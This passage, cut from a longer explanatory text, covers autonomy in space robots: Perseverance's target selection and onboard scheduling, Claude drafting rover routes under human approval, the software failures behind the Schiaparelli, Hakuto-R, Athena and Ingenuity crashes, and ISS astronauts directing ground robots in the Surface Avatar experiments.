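The best evidence that AEGIS works comes from Curiosity. Francis and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* in 2017 that, over 2.5 km of unexplored ground, AEGIS picked the material scientists most wanted over 93 percent of the time. Pointing without any target selection would have hit it about 24 percent of the time. The study didn't compare AEGIS with a scientist choosing from the same pictures, but scientists couldn't choose targets during the hours when AEGIS did. AEGIS let the rover take targeted measurements in time it would otherwise have spent on less specific observations.

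If the rover picks a poor target, it loses a few minutes and a little energy, and scientists can still ask for another rock in the next plan. But people choose which rocks to drill for samples, even though that decision has to wait for a full planning cycle, because the rover has a limited number of sample tubes and a mistake could use one up for good. In spring 2025, when eight tubes were left, the science team asked engineers for a way to empty a tube in case a better rock turned up later.

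### Rearranging the day

Perseverance can also make some decisions about when to do things. Its nuclear generator produces about 110 watts, which is less than the rover uses when it is awake and working, so the rover has to sleep to recharge its batteries. If the team fixes the start time of every activity in advance, the schedule has to include extra time in case each one takes longer than expected. If a plan reserved an hour each for six activities that usually take 45 minutes, the rover would spend about 90 minutes awake with nothing to do.

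The onboard planner lets the rover use such gaps. According to a JPL presentation on the software, the operations team sends a list of activities, marking which are mandatory, which are optional, and which must finish before others can start. The planner then makes a schedule from this list. It predicts how much energy and data storage the rover will have, sets when the rover sleeps and wakes, and adds time to heat the equipment, combining heating periods where it can.

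The planner makes a new schedule when the plan starts, the rover wakes up, an activity fails or can't go ahead, an activity finishes much earlier or later than expected, or a timer runs out (JPL, 2025). If a drive ends half an hour early, the rover can start the next activity or go to sleep sooner. If an activity fails, the planner can use the time for another activity on the list.

To save computing time, the planner places activities one at a time and doesn't go back to change an earlier placement. Suppose the rover has 100 units of energy to spare, and three optional activities need 60, 50 and 50. The planner places the first and has only 40 units left, so it leaves out the other two, although both would have fitted without the first. A more thorough search would find that better combination. But the simple method makes the rover's behavior easier to predict, since the team knows the order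 in which the planner considers activities and can put the ones they care about first.

The energy saved by the planner is harder to measure than the distance gained from AutoNav. Engineers can't run the same sol twice, once with a fixed schedule and once with the planner, so they have to estimate by simulation how much energy the rover would have used on the fixed schedule. The planner is likely to save more on a sol of long self-driven drives, which vary more in length, than on a sol of short, predictable measurements.

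### Routes drafted by an AI model on Earth

Anthropic's Claude set the waypoints for Perseverance's drives of 8 and 10 December 2025, which covered 210 m and 246 m. Human planners had drawn the routes for NASA's Mars rovers for 28 years, usually with waypoints no more than 100 m apart. Claude did their job for these two drives, using the same images and data, and the rover gained no new authority. NASA JPL reports that Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples before laying out the path.

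Claude ran on Earth and had no part in the drive once the commands had been sent. The rover steered itself between waypoints, as on any other drive. Claude was at about level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, since its proposal went ahead only with human approval. Some coverage has confused this with self-driving. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* describes the route as "planned and executed entirely" by Claude.

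The engineers checked over 500,000 variables on the virtual rover to ensure that the commands were fully compatible with the real rover's software. But a simulation can only include ground that its makers know about, and orbital images miss many rocks that are large enough to matter, so the rover still had to make its own checks on Mars even after a safe result in the simulation. At Snowdrift Peak, for example, AutoNav had to steer around a rock 35 cm across, which would span only one or two pixels in the best orbital map.

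Two successful drives are too few to estimate reliably how often the model would choose a bad route. The method would probably reduce the planners' workload. Anthropic, which makes the model, reports that the engineers expect it to halve their route-planning time, though this is an early estimate.

According to Anthropic, the human planners also changed the plan slightly, dividing one part of the route more finely because ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples more clearly on both sides of a narrow corridor. If a waypoint had led toward a boulder, AutoNav would probably have found a way around it or stopped. But AutoNav doesn't detect sand by itself, so the rover depended on someone noticing the ripples before the commands were sent.

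## Landers and a helicopter that no one could correct in time

When Perseverance meets ground it can't handle, it can stop and wait for people on Earth, but a spacecraft falling toward a planet can't. It must slow down by the right amount at the right height, and if its software does nothing, it crashes. An engine can hold a lander up only until the fuel runs out, and a helicopter can hover only while its software can measure how fast it is drifting.

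Designers of these vehicles therefore let software make every decision in the descent, from opening the parachute to shutting down the engines. The software estimates height, speed and direction from sensor readings, and takes each step when the estimate reaches a set value. Investigators have published detailed accounts of where this process failed in several crashes.

### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

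The European Space Agency (ESA) sent the Schiaparelli lander to Mars in 2016 to demonstrate a landing before a later rover mission. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the findings of the official inquiry, which reconstructed the 19 October descent to the second.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:42:22 | Schiaparelli detects the atmosphere |
| 14:45:23 | The software fires the parachute |
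| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on and measures the distance to the ground |
| 14:46:46 | The software starts using the radar readings, although they conflict with its other data |
| 14:46:49 | It releases the parachute |
| 14:46:51 | It starts the thrusters |
| 14:46:54 | It stops the thrusters, 3.7 km above the ground |
| 14:47:28 | Schiaparelli hits the ground at about 150 m/s, 37 seconds before the planned landing |

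According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016), the parachute opened at a height of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h and shook the craft harder than engineers had expected. An inertial measurement unit, a sensor that detects rotation and acceleration, reached the highest rate of rotation it could report and set a warning flag. While the flag was on, the software calculated the craft's orientation as if it were turning steadily at that maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second. By the time the flag cleared, the software's estimate of the craft's orientation was off by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down.

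The engineers had believed that the flag would stay on for only 15 milliseconds. If the maximum rate were 180 degrees a second (an invented figure), the software would have added

180 × 0.015 = 2.7 degrees

in that time, which is a small error. To add 165 degrees at the same rate, the flag would have to stay on for about 0.9 seconds.

The radar itself worked properly. It measured distance along the axis of the craft, so the software had to correct for tilt:

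altitude = measured distance × cos(tilt)

The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so the software converted a true height of 3.7 km into an altitude of about −3.6 km. It detected that the radar and the inertial data disagreed. But the designers had programmed it to use the radar anyway if the conflict lasted more than five seconds, because they had reasoned that the craft could not land without radar. They had prepared for a faulty radar but had not considered that the tilt estimate might be wrong.

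The decisions that followed were correct for a craft at that altitude. It was below the height for releasing the parachute, so the software released it. The software was to stop the thrusters once the craft's energy fell below a set value. For each kilogram, with Martian gravity at 3.7 m/s², that energy was

3.7 × (−3,600) + ½ × speed²

The first part is about −13,300 joules, and even a speed of 100 m/s would add only 5,000. The thrusters therefore stopped after three seconds instead of thirty. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* adds that the craft then activated its ground systems as if it had landed, while still falling.

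The lander had to make its own decisions. It crashed 125 seconds after its parachute fired, well before any signal from it could have reached Earth. Even with no delay, a person would have had only 30 seconds to act between the radar switching on and the parachute's release. Someone watching the altitude might have noticed that a negative reading was impossible, but a simple software check could have caught it sooner.

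The inquiry recommended several checks of this kind. For example, the software should reject a negative altitude, or a drop from 3.7 km to below zero within a second. Radar echoes from the ground should also have ruled out the possibility that the craft was upside down. The board thought the software could even have used the radar to recalculate the craft's tilt, and that a landing might still have been possible. None of its 16 recommendations was for more human control during the descent.

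The inquiry also found that nobody had measured how long the flag stayed on when the sensor was delivered, or tested what happened when the sensor reached its limit. The team had run many randomized simulations, but their model left out how a parachute's area pulsates at supersonic speeds. When NASA ran its own more detailed model after the crash, the rotation often exceeded the sensor's limit. Randomized simulations can't reveal an effect that the model omits, so the board asked for a separate worst-case analysis.

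According to Tolker-Nielsen, Schiaparelli would probably have landed if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, and the other weaknesses would then probably have gone unnoticed. A successful landing is therefore limited evidence that a design is sound. For the rover mission, the board recommended making full use of two inertial units and having NASA review the parachute model. That mission has not launched yet, so its landing system has not been tested in a Mars landing.

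### A correct reading that the software rejected

The Japanese company ispace lost its first Hakuto-R lander on the Moon on 26 April 2023. ispace (2023) attributed the crash to software that rejected correct altitude measurements. The lander began its descent from about 100 km at 00:40 Japanese time. It then crossed a cliff about 3 km high, which jatan.space's *Moon Monday #129* identifies as the rim of Atlas crater. The ground dropped away, so the altitude measured by the laser rangefinder rose sharply.

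The software had a filter to protect the lander from a broken rangefinder. In simplified form, it rejected a reading if

|measured altitude − estimated altitude| > limit

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the estimate was 8 km, the rangefinder measured 11 km and the limit was 1 km. The software would reject the reading and keep its estimate. The next reading would also be about 3 km above the estimate, so the software would reject that one too. Without the rangefinder, it could not correct the error that made the readings look wrong.

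At about 01:43, the scheduled landing time, the software put the lander's altitude at zero. The lander was in fact upright and descending at less than 1 m/s, as it should have been just before touchdown, but about 5 km above the ground. It continued at low speed until it ran out of fuel, then fell. From 5 km, under lunar gravity of 1.62 m/s², it would have hit the ground at about

√(2 × 1.62 × 5,000) ≈ 127 m/s.

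When a sensor conflicted with the software's estimate, Schiaparelli's software accepted the sensor and Hakuto-R's rejected it. The sensor was right in both landers. Their designers had planned for a bad reading but not for a bad estimate, so changing only the rule about whether to keep a conflicting sensor would be a poor remedy. Comparing the rejected readings with one another would be better. If they fall smoothly as the lander descends, the rangefinder is probably working, and the software should treat its own estimate as suspect. But a rangefinder can also be consistently wrong, so the software needs a terrain map or another sensor to check whether the readings or the estimate are correct.

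ispace also found a fault in its testing. It had changed the landing site after completing a major design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. The company responded by changing the software and widening the range of simulations.

ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed on 6 June 2025 for a different reason. ispace (2025) blamed the rangefinder hardware, not the guidance software. The rangefinder began giving valid readings too late for the lander to slow down. jatan.space's *Moon Monday #228* reports that the readings were correct only from about 1 km above the surface, and that ispace had switched rangefinders because the supplier had discontinued the earlier model. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025), company officials said the software fixes from the first mission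 had worked, but they had not yet established exactly what went wrong inside the rangefinder.

### Operators with a live link

A signal takes only 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so people on Earth can sometimes intervene. They could have done little for ispace's Resilience lander in its final seconds. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* gives the lander's last transmitted height as 193 m and its speed as 42 m/s, which left less than five seconds before impact.

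Operators had a better chance of correcting the first Hakuto-R lander, because it stayed aloft after the scheduled landing time. They would have had to recognize the mistake and have a command ready to make the software accept the rangefinder again, and the lander would have needed enough fuel to descend another 5 km. ispace has not reported whether a rescue was feasible.

Operators tried to rescue the lander Athena, which the American company Intuitive Machines sent to the Moon's south polar region in 2025. *Getting Back Up*, by Crain, Fischer and colleagues, gives the company's own account. Athena entered an orbit that took it within about 20 km of the surface, where the operators began testing its long-range laser rangefinder. The rangefinder returned either nothing or distances of less than 1 km. The operators spent three orbits, of about two hours each, repeating the tests and adjusting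 the settings.

Athena could also find its position by recognizing craters, but the team had loaded the necessary maps for only those three orbits. Without the maps, Athena would probably have come down outside the safe area, in rugged, shadowed terrain. The operators chose to land while the maps were still useful rather than wait and keep working on the rangefinder. They planned to keep adjusting it during the descent, hoping that a stronger signal near the ground would overcome the noise.

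Athena's altitude estimate was wrong by about 400 m, and the lander flew horizontally only 10 to 20 m above the surface. Before the vertical part of the landing had begun, a leg struck a crater rim while the lander was still moving sideways. Athena ended up on its side and worked for 13 hours.

The operators had a live link and several hours, but no working replacement for the rangefinder. They later discovered that the rangefinder's detector registered signals from the lunar surroundings even when its laser was off. Crain and colleagues trace the failure to the company treating the rangefinder as a finished commercial product and not doing enough of its own testing. The software carried out the planned manoeuvres correctly, but used the wrong altitude. People had decided to start the descent, so more human authority would not by itself have prevented the crash.

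Soon after Intuitive Machines' previous lander, Odysseus, launched in February 2024, its software rejected readings from the star trackers, cameras that work out a spacecraft's direction from the stars. Each reading consists of four numbers whose combined length should equal 1. The software allowed a difference of 0.002, but the actual difference was 0.003. Odysseus was losing power because its solar panels were pointing the wrong way, so the operators turned it toward the Sun by manual command, then uploaded a correction that made the software accept the readings. The mistake was much the same as Hakuto-R's, but a live link was enough to fix it because Odysseus was coasting through space and the operators had time to respond.

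The operators had less success with a repair just before landing. A wiring fault had disabled the lander's own rangefinders, so they uploaded software to use a NASA instrument on board instead. The instrument worked, but it sent the bytes of each number in the reverse of the order the navigation software expected. In a two-byte number, this turns 1 into 256. The software never used the measurements, and Odysseus also tipped over. Because the wiring fault kept the rangefinders' lasers from firing, the operators could not discover the noise that later caused Athena's landing to fail.

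Orbit is therefore a useful fallback for a lunar lander, as long as the team tests the landing sensors before the lander leaves orbit. Crain and colleagues say the company's next lander, planned for late 2026, will spend 12 orbits near the Moon before committing to a landing. It will have backup rangefinders of different designs and enough terrain maps for several landing attempts.

### Ingenuity over bare sand

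NASA's Ingenuity helicopter traveled to Mars with Perseverance. Engineers planned up to five test flights in 30 days, but the helicopter made 72 over almost three years. Its authority was narrow. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Ingenuity Helicopter* explains that people on Earth set its flight path. The helicopter only had to follow the path and land.

Ingenuity estimated its position and speed from inertial data, height measurements and pictures from a ground-facing camera, according to *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025). Like the rover's visual odometry, the camera system needed visible features on the ground, such as pebbles. The engineers designed it for flat ground with many such features, a design that suited the first five flights.

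The helicopter later reached a region of steep, smooth sand ripples. On Flight 70, on 22 December 2023, it crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had yet encountered, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). SpaceNews reported that the navigation system began to have trouble on that flight and that Flight 71 ended in an emergency landing. Ingenuity touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 m/s, five times the speed it was built for, but seemed undamaged.

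The team planned Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, as a short vertical hop to find out where the helicopter was. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), Ingenuity climbed to 12 m, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. At about 20 seconds, the software could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting.

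Twelve seconds is long enough for a small error to become dangerous. Without the camera, software has to calculate sideways speed mostly from acceleration, and it can mistake part of gravity for sideways acceleration if its estimate of tilt is slightly wrong. For an error of one degree on Mars, this is

3.7 × sin(1°) ≈ 0.065 m/s²

A one-degree error would put the speed estimate off by nearly 0.8 m/s after 12 seconds, and the helicopter was built to land at no more than about 0.5 m/s sideways. The one-degree figure is an illustration, not a finding of the investigation. Hovering longer would not have helped, because the software needed the same speed estimate to hold the helicopter's position.

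The investigators think Ingenuity most likely hit the slope of a ripple while moving sideways at high speed, then pitched and rolled so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped. They have little data from the last moments. SpaceNews reports that the blades may instead have broken just before touchdown, because of fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71.

The weak point was an estimate that depended on the ground below, which was unlike the ground engineers had designed for. Nobody on Earth could have intervened during the last 12 seconds. The team had a warning from Flight 71, but the helicopter was already standing in the sand, so any flight out would have carried a similar risk. Keeping it on the ground would also have ended its flights. Another attempt was a reasonable gamble because the helicopter had already flown more than 30 times as far as planned.

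The investigators recommended navigation that can handle terrain with few features, and more reliable data transmission when something goes wrong. Engineers are considering these lessons for Mars Chopper, a much larger helicopter that is still a concept.

### Finding a safe spot on the way down

Perseverance's landing in February 2021 shows that the same kind of handover can work. During the parachute descent, the Lander Vision System compared camera pictures with an orbital map, much as the rover later did on the ground. It then directed the craft toward ground that people had already marked as safe. Before the correction, the estimated position could be wrong by up to 3,200 m. According to *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024), the system could reduce the error to 40 m as the craft descended from an altitude of 4,200 m to 2,000 m.

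A team that had to allow for an error of 3,200 m in every direction would need a safe zone 6.4 km across. With an error of 40 m, the zone would need to be only 80 m across, which is 1/6,400 of the area. Perseverance could therefore aim for small safe patches in a crater that also contained cliffs, boulders and sand. No human could have chosen the patch from Earth, because the necessary information arrived only during the descent.

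The system could also correct errors that had built up earlier. Schiaparelli determined its orientation from the Sun before entering the atmosphere, then tracked it by adding up its rotations, so one second of bad readings made every later estimate wrong. Perseverance could check its estimates against new pictures of the ground. However, this is evidence from only one successful landing, and the method assumes that the ground is roughly flat and already mapped.

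ispace plans to use a similar method in future. An outside review of the Resilience crash produced seven recommendations, which the company announced in ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026). Its response includes adding terrain-relative navigation, according to a summary for investors, Japan IR's *Notice Regarding the Results of the Mission 2 “Improvement Task Force” Review* (2026). The company also expected to spend up to 1.5 billion yen more on choosing new landing sensors and expanding tests for its next two missions.

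A map would have helped the first Hakuto-R lander recognize the crater rim, but it would not have replaced a working rangefinder. Crain and colleagues report that Athena's crater recognition worked from orbit down to below 10 km. It was less reliable closer to the ground. Intuitive Machines' chief executive said that pictures taken from 100 km up did not accurately show how craters look from lower down in the low polar sunlight, according to Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown* (2025).

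## Astronauts in orbit directing robots on the ground

People on Earth could not have corrected Schiaparelli or Ingenuity in time, but a crew orbiting Mars would be close enough to steer a robot on the surface almost directly. In *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin*, Schmaus, Leidner and colleagues put the round-trip signal delay between Earth and Mars at 6 to 42 minutes. From orbit it could be less than a second. They expect robots directed this way to build the power supply, habitat and return vehicle that people would need before landing.

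An orbiting crew could answer a robot quickly but would have little time to spare. In the ask-or-act formula, the loss from waiting (kT) is then almost zero, but the loss from interrupting someone (c) is large. Suppose the robot is wrong 10 percent of the time and the astronaut 2 percent, as with the survey robot and its engineer. A question is worth asking only if the loss from the interruption is less than 8 percent of the loss from an error. If dropping a container would lose 10 minutes, the interruption must lose less than 48 seconds.

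An orbiting crew can choose how much to delegate to robots for each task. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and ESA call this scalable autonomy, a form of adjustable autonomy in which the human picks the setting. From 2022 to 2025, they tested it in a series of experiments called Surface Avatar. Astronauts on the International Space Station played the orbiting crew, directing robots at a simulated Martian site in Oberpfaffenhofen, near Munich.

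The station is only about 400 km up, but its signals to the site travel through relay satellites about 36,000 km above the Earth. A command and its reply make four trips of roughly that length, which takes

4 × 36,000 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 0.5 seconds.

Processing and ground networks bring the delay to about 0.8 seconds. A direct radio link would be much faster, but Schmaus and colleagues report that an earlier experiment using one could run for only 8 minutes at a time, while the station was in view.

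### Two experiments that left astronauts wanting the other mode

Surface Avatar grew out of two experiments that gave astronauts opposite kinds of control. In one, SUPVIS Justin, astronauts could only assign tasks to Rollin' Justin, DLR's wheeled humanoid robot, which worked out the movements itself. Paolo Nespoli, Jack Fischer and Randy Bresnik took part in August 2017, and Scott Tingle in March 2018. They used a tablet to direct the robot as it inspected equipment and cleaned solar panels. The astronauts completed every task, including some they had not practised before their flights.

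All four still asked for commands that would combine several actions into one, and for a way to move the arm or open the hand directly when the robot could not solve a problem alone.

In Analog-1, in 2019, Luca Parmitano controlled ESA's Interact rover directly, driving it with a joystick and moving its arm with a force-feedback device strapped to his hand. Robohub's *How do we control robots on the moon?* (2022), written by three of the researchers, explains why delayed touch feedback can be dangerous. If the robot's arm hits a rock, the astronaut keeps pushing for up to a second before feeling it. The software therefore tracks energy, which is force multiplied by distance, and does not allow the robot to put more energy into its surroundings than the astronaut put into the controls.

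Suppose the astronaut pushes with a force of 5 newtons over 4 cm, which takes 0.2 joules. If the robot's arm then presses on a rock with 20 newtons, it can move only

0.2 ÷ 20 = 0.01 m, or 1 cm,

before it has used up that energy. (These numbers are invented.) The software slows the arm to keep it within this limit. Parmitano completed all his sampling tasks, then asked whether the robot could do more on its own.

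### A menu built from what the robot knows

Surface Avatar put both kinds of control on one laptop. For supervised autonomy, the astronaut chooses commands from a menu that the robot's software keeps up to date, as Bauer, Köpken and colleagues (2025) describe in *System Architecture and Design Considerations for the Humanoid Robot Rollin’ Justin*.

Justin has two stores of knowledge. One holds lasting facts about objects, such as a container's shape and what the robot can do with it. The other records each object's current location and state. Each action is a template with two parts. For picking up a container, the first part might state that the robot's hand must be empty beforehand and will hold the container afterwards. The second part gives the basic movements needed.

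The software uses these to build the menu in four steps:

1. It lists every action that the templates allow with the objects currently around the robot.
2. It removes actions that are not on an approved list. By default the robot would offer to pick up any object, including ones that are too large or heavy for it.
3. For each remaining action, it finds the shortest series of steps that would make the action possible.
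4. It applies filters set by people, such as dropping actions that need too many steps or involve distant objects.

Without the filters, the menu would soon be too long to use. With ten objects, a single action such as "put this on that" gives 10 × 9 = 90 commands.

The astronaut sees the robot's camera view with a blue outline drawn where the software estimates each object to be. Clicking an outline brings up the commands for that object. The outlines also let the astronaut check the software's estimates, which nobody could do during Schiaparelli's descent. If an outline sits beside the real container instead of around it, the astronaut can see the error before giving a command.

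Engineers decide which actions can ever appear on the menu, the astronaut picks one, and the robot chooses the grasp and the path. An action on the menu can still be impossible, because the software checks only the logical steps. Bauer and colleagues accept this because the software has to update the menu after every action, and planning the actual movements for every entry would take too long. If nobody wrote a template for a job, it never appears on the menu, and the astronaut has to do it by controlling the robot directly.

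### Fetching a sample container by command and by hand

In supervised autonomy, an astronaut who wants Justin to fetch a sample container from a handover station clicks on the container and chooses the command to pick it up. The planner works out the steps, such as driving to the station and reaching for the container, then looks for arm movements that avoid hitting anything. If one grasp is impossible, it tries another, and if none works, it looks for a different series of steps. The astronaut can turn to another robot once Justin starts work.

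To do the same job by teleoperation, the astronaut first selects driving. The joystick immediately moves a virtual Justin on the screen, and the real robot follows it. Software slows the robot as it approaches an obstacle, so Bauer and colleagues classify this as shared control. The astronaut then selects the arm and guides it to the container with the force-feedback device. If the arm is moving at 10 cm a second when it touches something, it will travel another 8 cm before even an instant reaction from the astronaut reaches it. Finally, the astronaut closes the grip on the device to close the robot's fingers.

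Only one mode can be active at a time. If the astronaut gives a menu command while steering, the robot carries out the command and ignores the hand controls until it has finished.

Switching modes also created problems. In an early version, the robot's hand jumped to match the astronaut's grip as soon as the astronaut began steering. The hand now stays still until the astronaut's grip passes through the matching position. If the robot is already holding something, its hand locks, and the astronaut has to unlock it before the robot can let go.

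The rule that the robot finishes its action before accepting steering is harder to defend, because the astronaut may see the action going wrong halfway through. *Enhancing Scalable Autonomy Space Teleoperation with User Intervention During Task Execution* (Manaparampil, Köpken and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to step in. In one version, the force-feedback device guides the astronaut's hand along with the robot's planned movement. The robot carries on as long as the hand follows, but if the astronaut moves differently, the software treats this as a wish to take over. Similarly, a pilot could overrule an H-mode aircraft by pushing on the stick. The team tried the method in the 2025 session on the station and in a separate user study on the ground.

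### The sessions from 2022 to 2025

The team added robots and made the tasks harder as the series went on.

| Date | Astronauts | Robots | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Samantha Cristoforetti, Jessica Watkins | Justin | Preliminary tests |
| July 2023 | Frank Rubio | Justin, Interact, an arm on a lander | Return a sample tube; place a seismometer on the ground |
| January 2024 | Marcus Wandt | Justin, Interact, Bert | Insert a peg into a hole with two robots holding it; explore narrow spaces |
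| 2024, ending in July | Jeanette Epps, Tracy Dyson | Justin, Interact, Bert | Pick up screws; rearrange sample tubes; collect samples and take them to a lander |
| 24 July 2025 | Jonny Kim | Justin, Interact, Bert, Spot | Collect sample containers; explore a cave |

Bert is a small four-legged robot built by DLR. Spot is a larger four-legged robot with an arm, made by Boston Dynamics and programmed by ESA for this work.

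Rubio mostly directed his three robots by pointing and clicking, and took direct control when he needed it, according to ESA's *Orbiting astronaut oversees robot team on Earth*. The robots took turns during his session. *Everything Is Awesome If You Are Part of a (Robotic) Team* (Lii, Kruger and colleagues, 2024) reports that Wandt's session was the first in which two robots handled the same part at once.

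Epps and Dyson had more to work out for themselves. In one task, engineers made Justin fail on purpose to see how the astronauts would deal with it. ESA's *Controlling a robot team from space* describes another task, in which Epps and Dyson received a goal instead of a list of steps. The engineer who designed that task said the astronauts could solve problems along the way without help from the ground.

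### Four robots and a jammed leg

Kim's session in July 2025 was the last and most difficult. In the first part, Spot searched rough ground for sample containers and carried them to a handover station, where Justin picked them up and took them to a lander. ESA's *Human minds, robotic hands* reports that Spot missed one container, detected the failure, tried again and succeeded. It also waited for Justin to clear the station before fetching the next container. In earlier sessions, an astronaut had to steer Interact through this kind of task.

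Kim could therefore concentrate on Justin, which he directed with both menu commands and direct control. He also picked up one container by manually controlling the Interact rover. The session included the same job in both modes, but with different robots, and neither agency has published a comparison of the times.

In the second part, Interact carried Bert to a cave. Kim used the rover's arm to move a boulder from the entrance and set Bert on the ground. One of Bert's legs then jammed. The engineers had planned this, and DLR's *The remote-controlled colleague* says Kim did not know about it beforehand. Bert's software could learn a new way of walking by reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries different actions and favors those that score well. Kim had Bert try several gaits and rated them until Bert found one that worked on three legs. He then guided it through the cave with a joystick.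 According to DLR's *Crossing to Mars* (2025), he finished every task, including the optional ones, within the two and a half hours available.

The jammed leg surprised Kim but not the engineers, who had already given Bert a way to deal with it. A robot may have no suitable way to deal with a real fault. Still, the exercise shows a sensible way to divide the work. Bert generated the gaits, which Kim would have struggled to produce by moving individual legs, and Kim judged the results.

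The cave test is weaker evidence of what astronauts prefer, because accounts differ on whether Kim chose to steer the robot himself. DLR says he "opted for manual control", but *Promises and Challenges of Robotic Quadrupeds for Space Exploration* (Seidel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) says the team assigned him to steer Bert by joystick. The paper recommends a lot of autonomy for searching open ground and more human control in tight spaces, where the robot has to move delicately and a person has to decide what is worth a closer look. But the radio signal weakened even in the team's artificial cave, so a robot that depends on steering is most likely to lose contact where it most needs an operator. Seidel and colleagues therefore want the robot to have a fallback state in which it pauses, assesses the situation and retreats.

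### Why an astronaut might delegate one task and steer the next

The clearest evidence of what an operator does when free to choose between manual control and automation comes from a 2022 test on Mount Etna. Thomas Reiter, a former astronaut, controlled a rover on a lava field from a room in nearby Catania. He could drive it with a joystick or place markers on a map for it to reach by itself. He could also guide its arm by hand or let it detect and collect rocks. Robohub reports that he often used the automatic rock collection but was less keen on the automatic driving, apparently because it took more effort than the joystick.

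A rough calculation shows how that can happen. Delegating a task saves the operator time if

time to give the command + time spent watching + chance of failure × time to fix it < time to steer

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that collecting a rock by hand takes 180 seconds and driving 5 m by joystick takes 30. Commanding the robot to do either task automatically takes 20 seconds. The operator watches the automatic rock collection for 40 seconds and the automatic drive for 30. The automatic drive never fails, but the automatic rock collection fails 20 percent of the time, and the operator then has to do it by hand.

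| Operator's time | Collecting a rock | Driving 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Steering by hand | 180 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Delegating and watching | 20 + 40 + 36 = 96 seconds | 20 + 30 = 50 seconds |
| Delegating without watching | 20 + 36 = 56 seconds | 20 seconds |

An operator who watches the robot should let it handle the rock but steer the drive manually, as Reiter tended to do. If the operator can safely look away, the robot should handle both. More automation may therefore save little work until the operator trusts the robot enough to stop watching.

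Several studies from the same program address the time astronauts spend watching robots. Köpken and Batti, in *Toward Robust Task Execution through Telerobotic Failure Recovery in Space Operations*, describe robots that detect their own failures and ask the astronaut or ground control for help, so the astronaut is free to command another robot. This works only for failures the robot can detect. A better view may help with the rest. *Cosmic Troubleshooting* (2024) reports that seeing the robot from outside, instead of through its own cameras, reduced people's mental workload and helped them find and correct planning errors.

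The choice between steering a robot and letting it decide for itself also depends on delay. If steering takes 20 small movements and the operator waits to see the result of each, a delay of 0.8 seconds adds 16 seconds. A delay of 25 minutes would add more than eight hours, so only a crew in orbit has a real choice.

### What the experiments leave untested

Bauer and colleagues report that astronauts completed every task in the six sessions up to 2024. This is good evidence that the system works under those conditions, but it can't show which mode works better because there were no failures to compare. Seven astronauts took part across the series, usually one at a time, and the team changed the robots, tasks and software between sessions. If Kim did better than Rubio, it could be because of Spot's autonomy, a better interface or Kim himself.

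The site also made things easier for the robots. Justin recognized objects by square printed tags, like simple barcodes. People could put tags on equipment sent to Mars, but not on the rocks already there. Rough ground and poor light would also make it harder for a robot to estimate where it is. Köpken's *Uncertainty-Aware Task Parameterization for Telerobotic Space Missions* notes that traditional planners assume perfect knowledge of the surroundings. It describes a planner, tested on Justin, that allows for errors in the robot's estimate of its position.

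Engineers were close to the robots throughout, and the astronauts could send the engineers questions. People on the ground also managed the filters that determined which commands the astronauts saw. Under this design, a crew orbiting Mars would have only a short delay to the robot, but if they needed a command that the filters had removed, they would have to wait for Earth to restore it. A mission could solve this by letting the crew change the filters, but the crew would need more training. DLR has also tried a chatbot that answers astronauts' questions about the robots and controls, but it replaces only part of what the engineers did.

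### Money, acceptance and the feeling of control

Surface Avatar let astronauts choose a mode for each task, but on most missions managers and engineers decide much of this years earlier. In *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams (2024) interviewed five of these managers and engineers about how they decide. Each worked for a different aerospace company and had about 5 to 25 years of experience. The interviews were by video or phone in November 2023 and lasted between half an hour and an hour.

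Some of their reasons were technical. One of them described a mission where autonomy is the only option, because the communication delay is an hour or more and operations last only a few minutes. Another said that computers fit for space are often too slow for complex software, so people have to make the harder decisions. Justin, by comparison, runs on ordinary computers, and its software is not yet approved for spaceflight.

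They considered cost just as important, but disagreed about whether autonomy saves money. One said that developing it often means "spending $100 to save a nickel", and that people are the cheapest computers available. Another expected autonomy to pay for itself many times over, because a company otherwise has to train and keep staff for work that rarely comes up. Both can be right, depending on how often the technology is used. If autonomy costs $10 million to develop and saves $1 million on each mission, it loses $9 million on a single mission and makes money from the eleventh onward. Several therefore favored it for large fleets and for technology they could reuse.

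The professionals said another reason was that people in the industry are used to having humans involved and often distrust a new autonomous system. Several planned to start new robots with more human control and give them more autonomy as data came in from space, much as Perseverance's team did with its position-finding software. One warned of the opposite problem, a false sense of security about autonomy.

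The operator's sense of control could matter even when it did not improve safety. One interviewee had given astronauts a role in a system that could run without them, so that they would feel involved during a long mission. Another interviewee's company let people abort an operation to build trust, although aborting at the wrong moment could make things more dangerous. Giving astronauts an unnecessary role seems harmless if the task is safe, and it may keep them alert. The abort option adds risk, which a designer could reduce by having the robot accept the command only at points where it can stop safely, and by telling the operator in advance where those points are.

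Five interviews can reveal reasons that engineers might not put in a technical paper, but not how common those reasons are across the industry. Smith and colleagues note that they spoke mostly to managers and engineers, and recommend interviewing more operators. This matters most for the sense of control, because the interviewees were largely describing what they thought other people wanted. The astronauts in SUPVIS Justin, who spoke for themselves, said they wanted direct control because they expected to meet situations that the robot could not handle.

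## Assistive arms and feeding robots: how much users want to hand over

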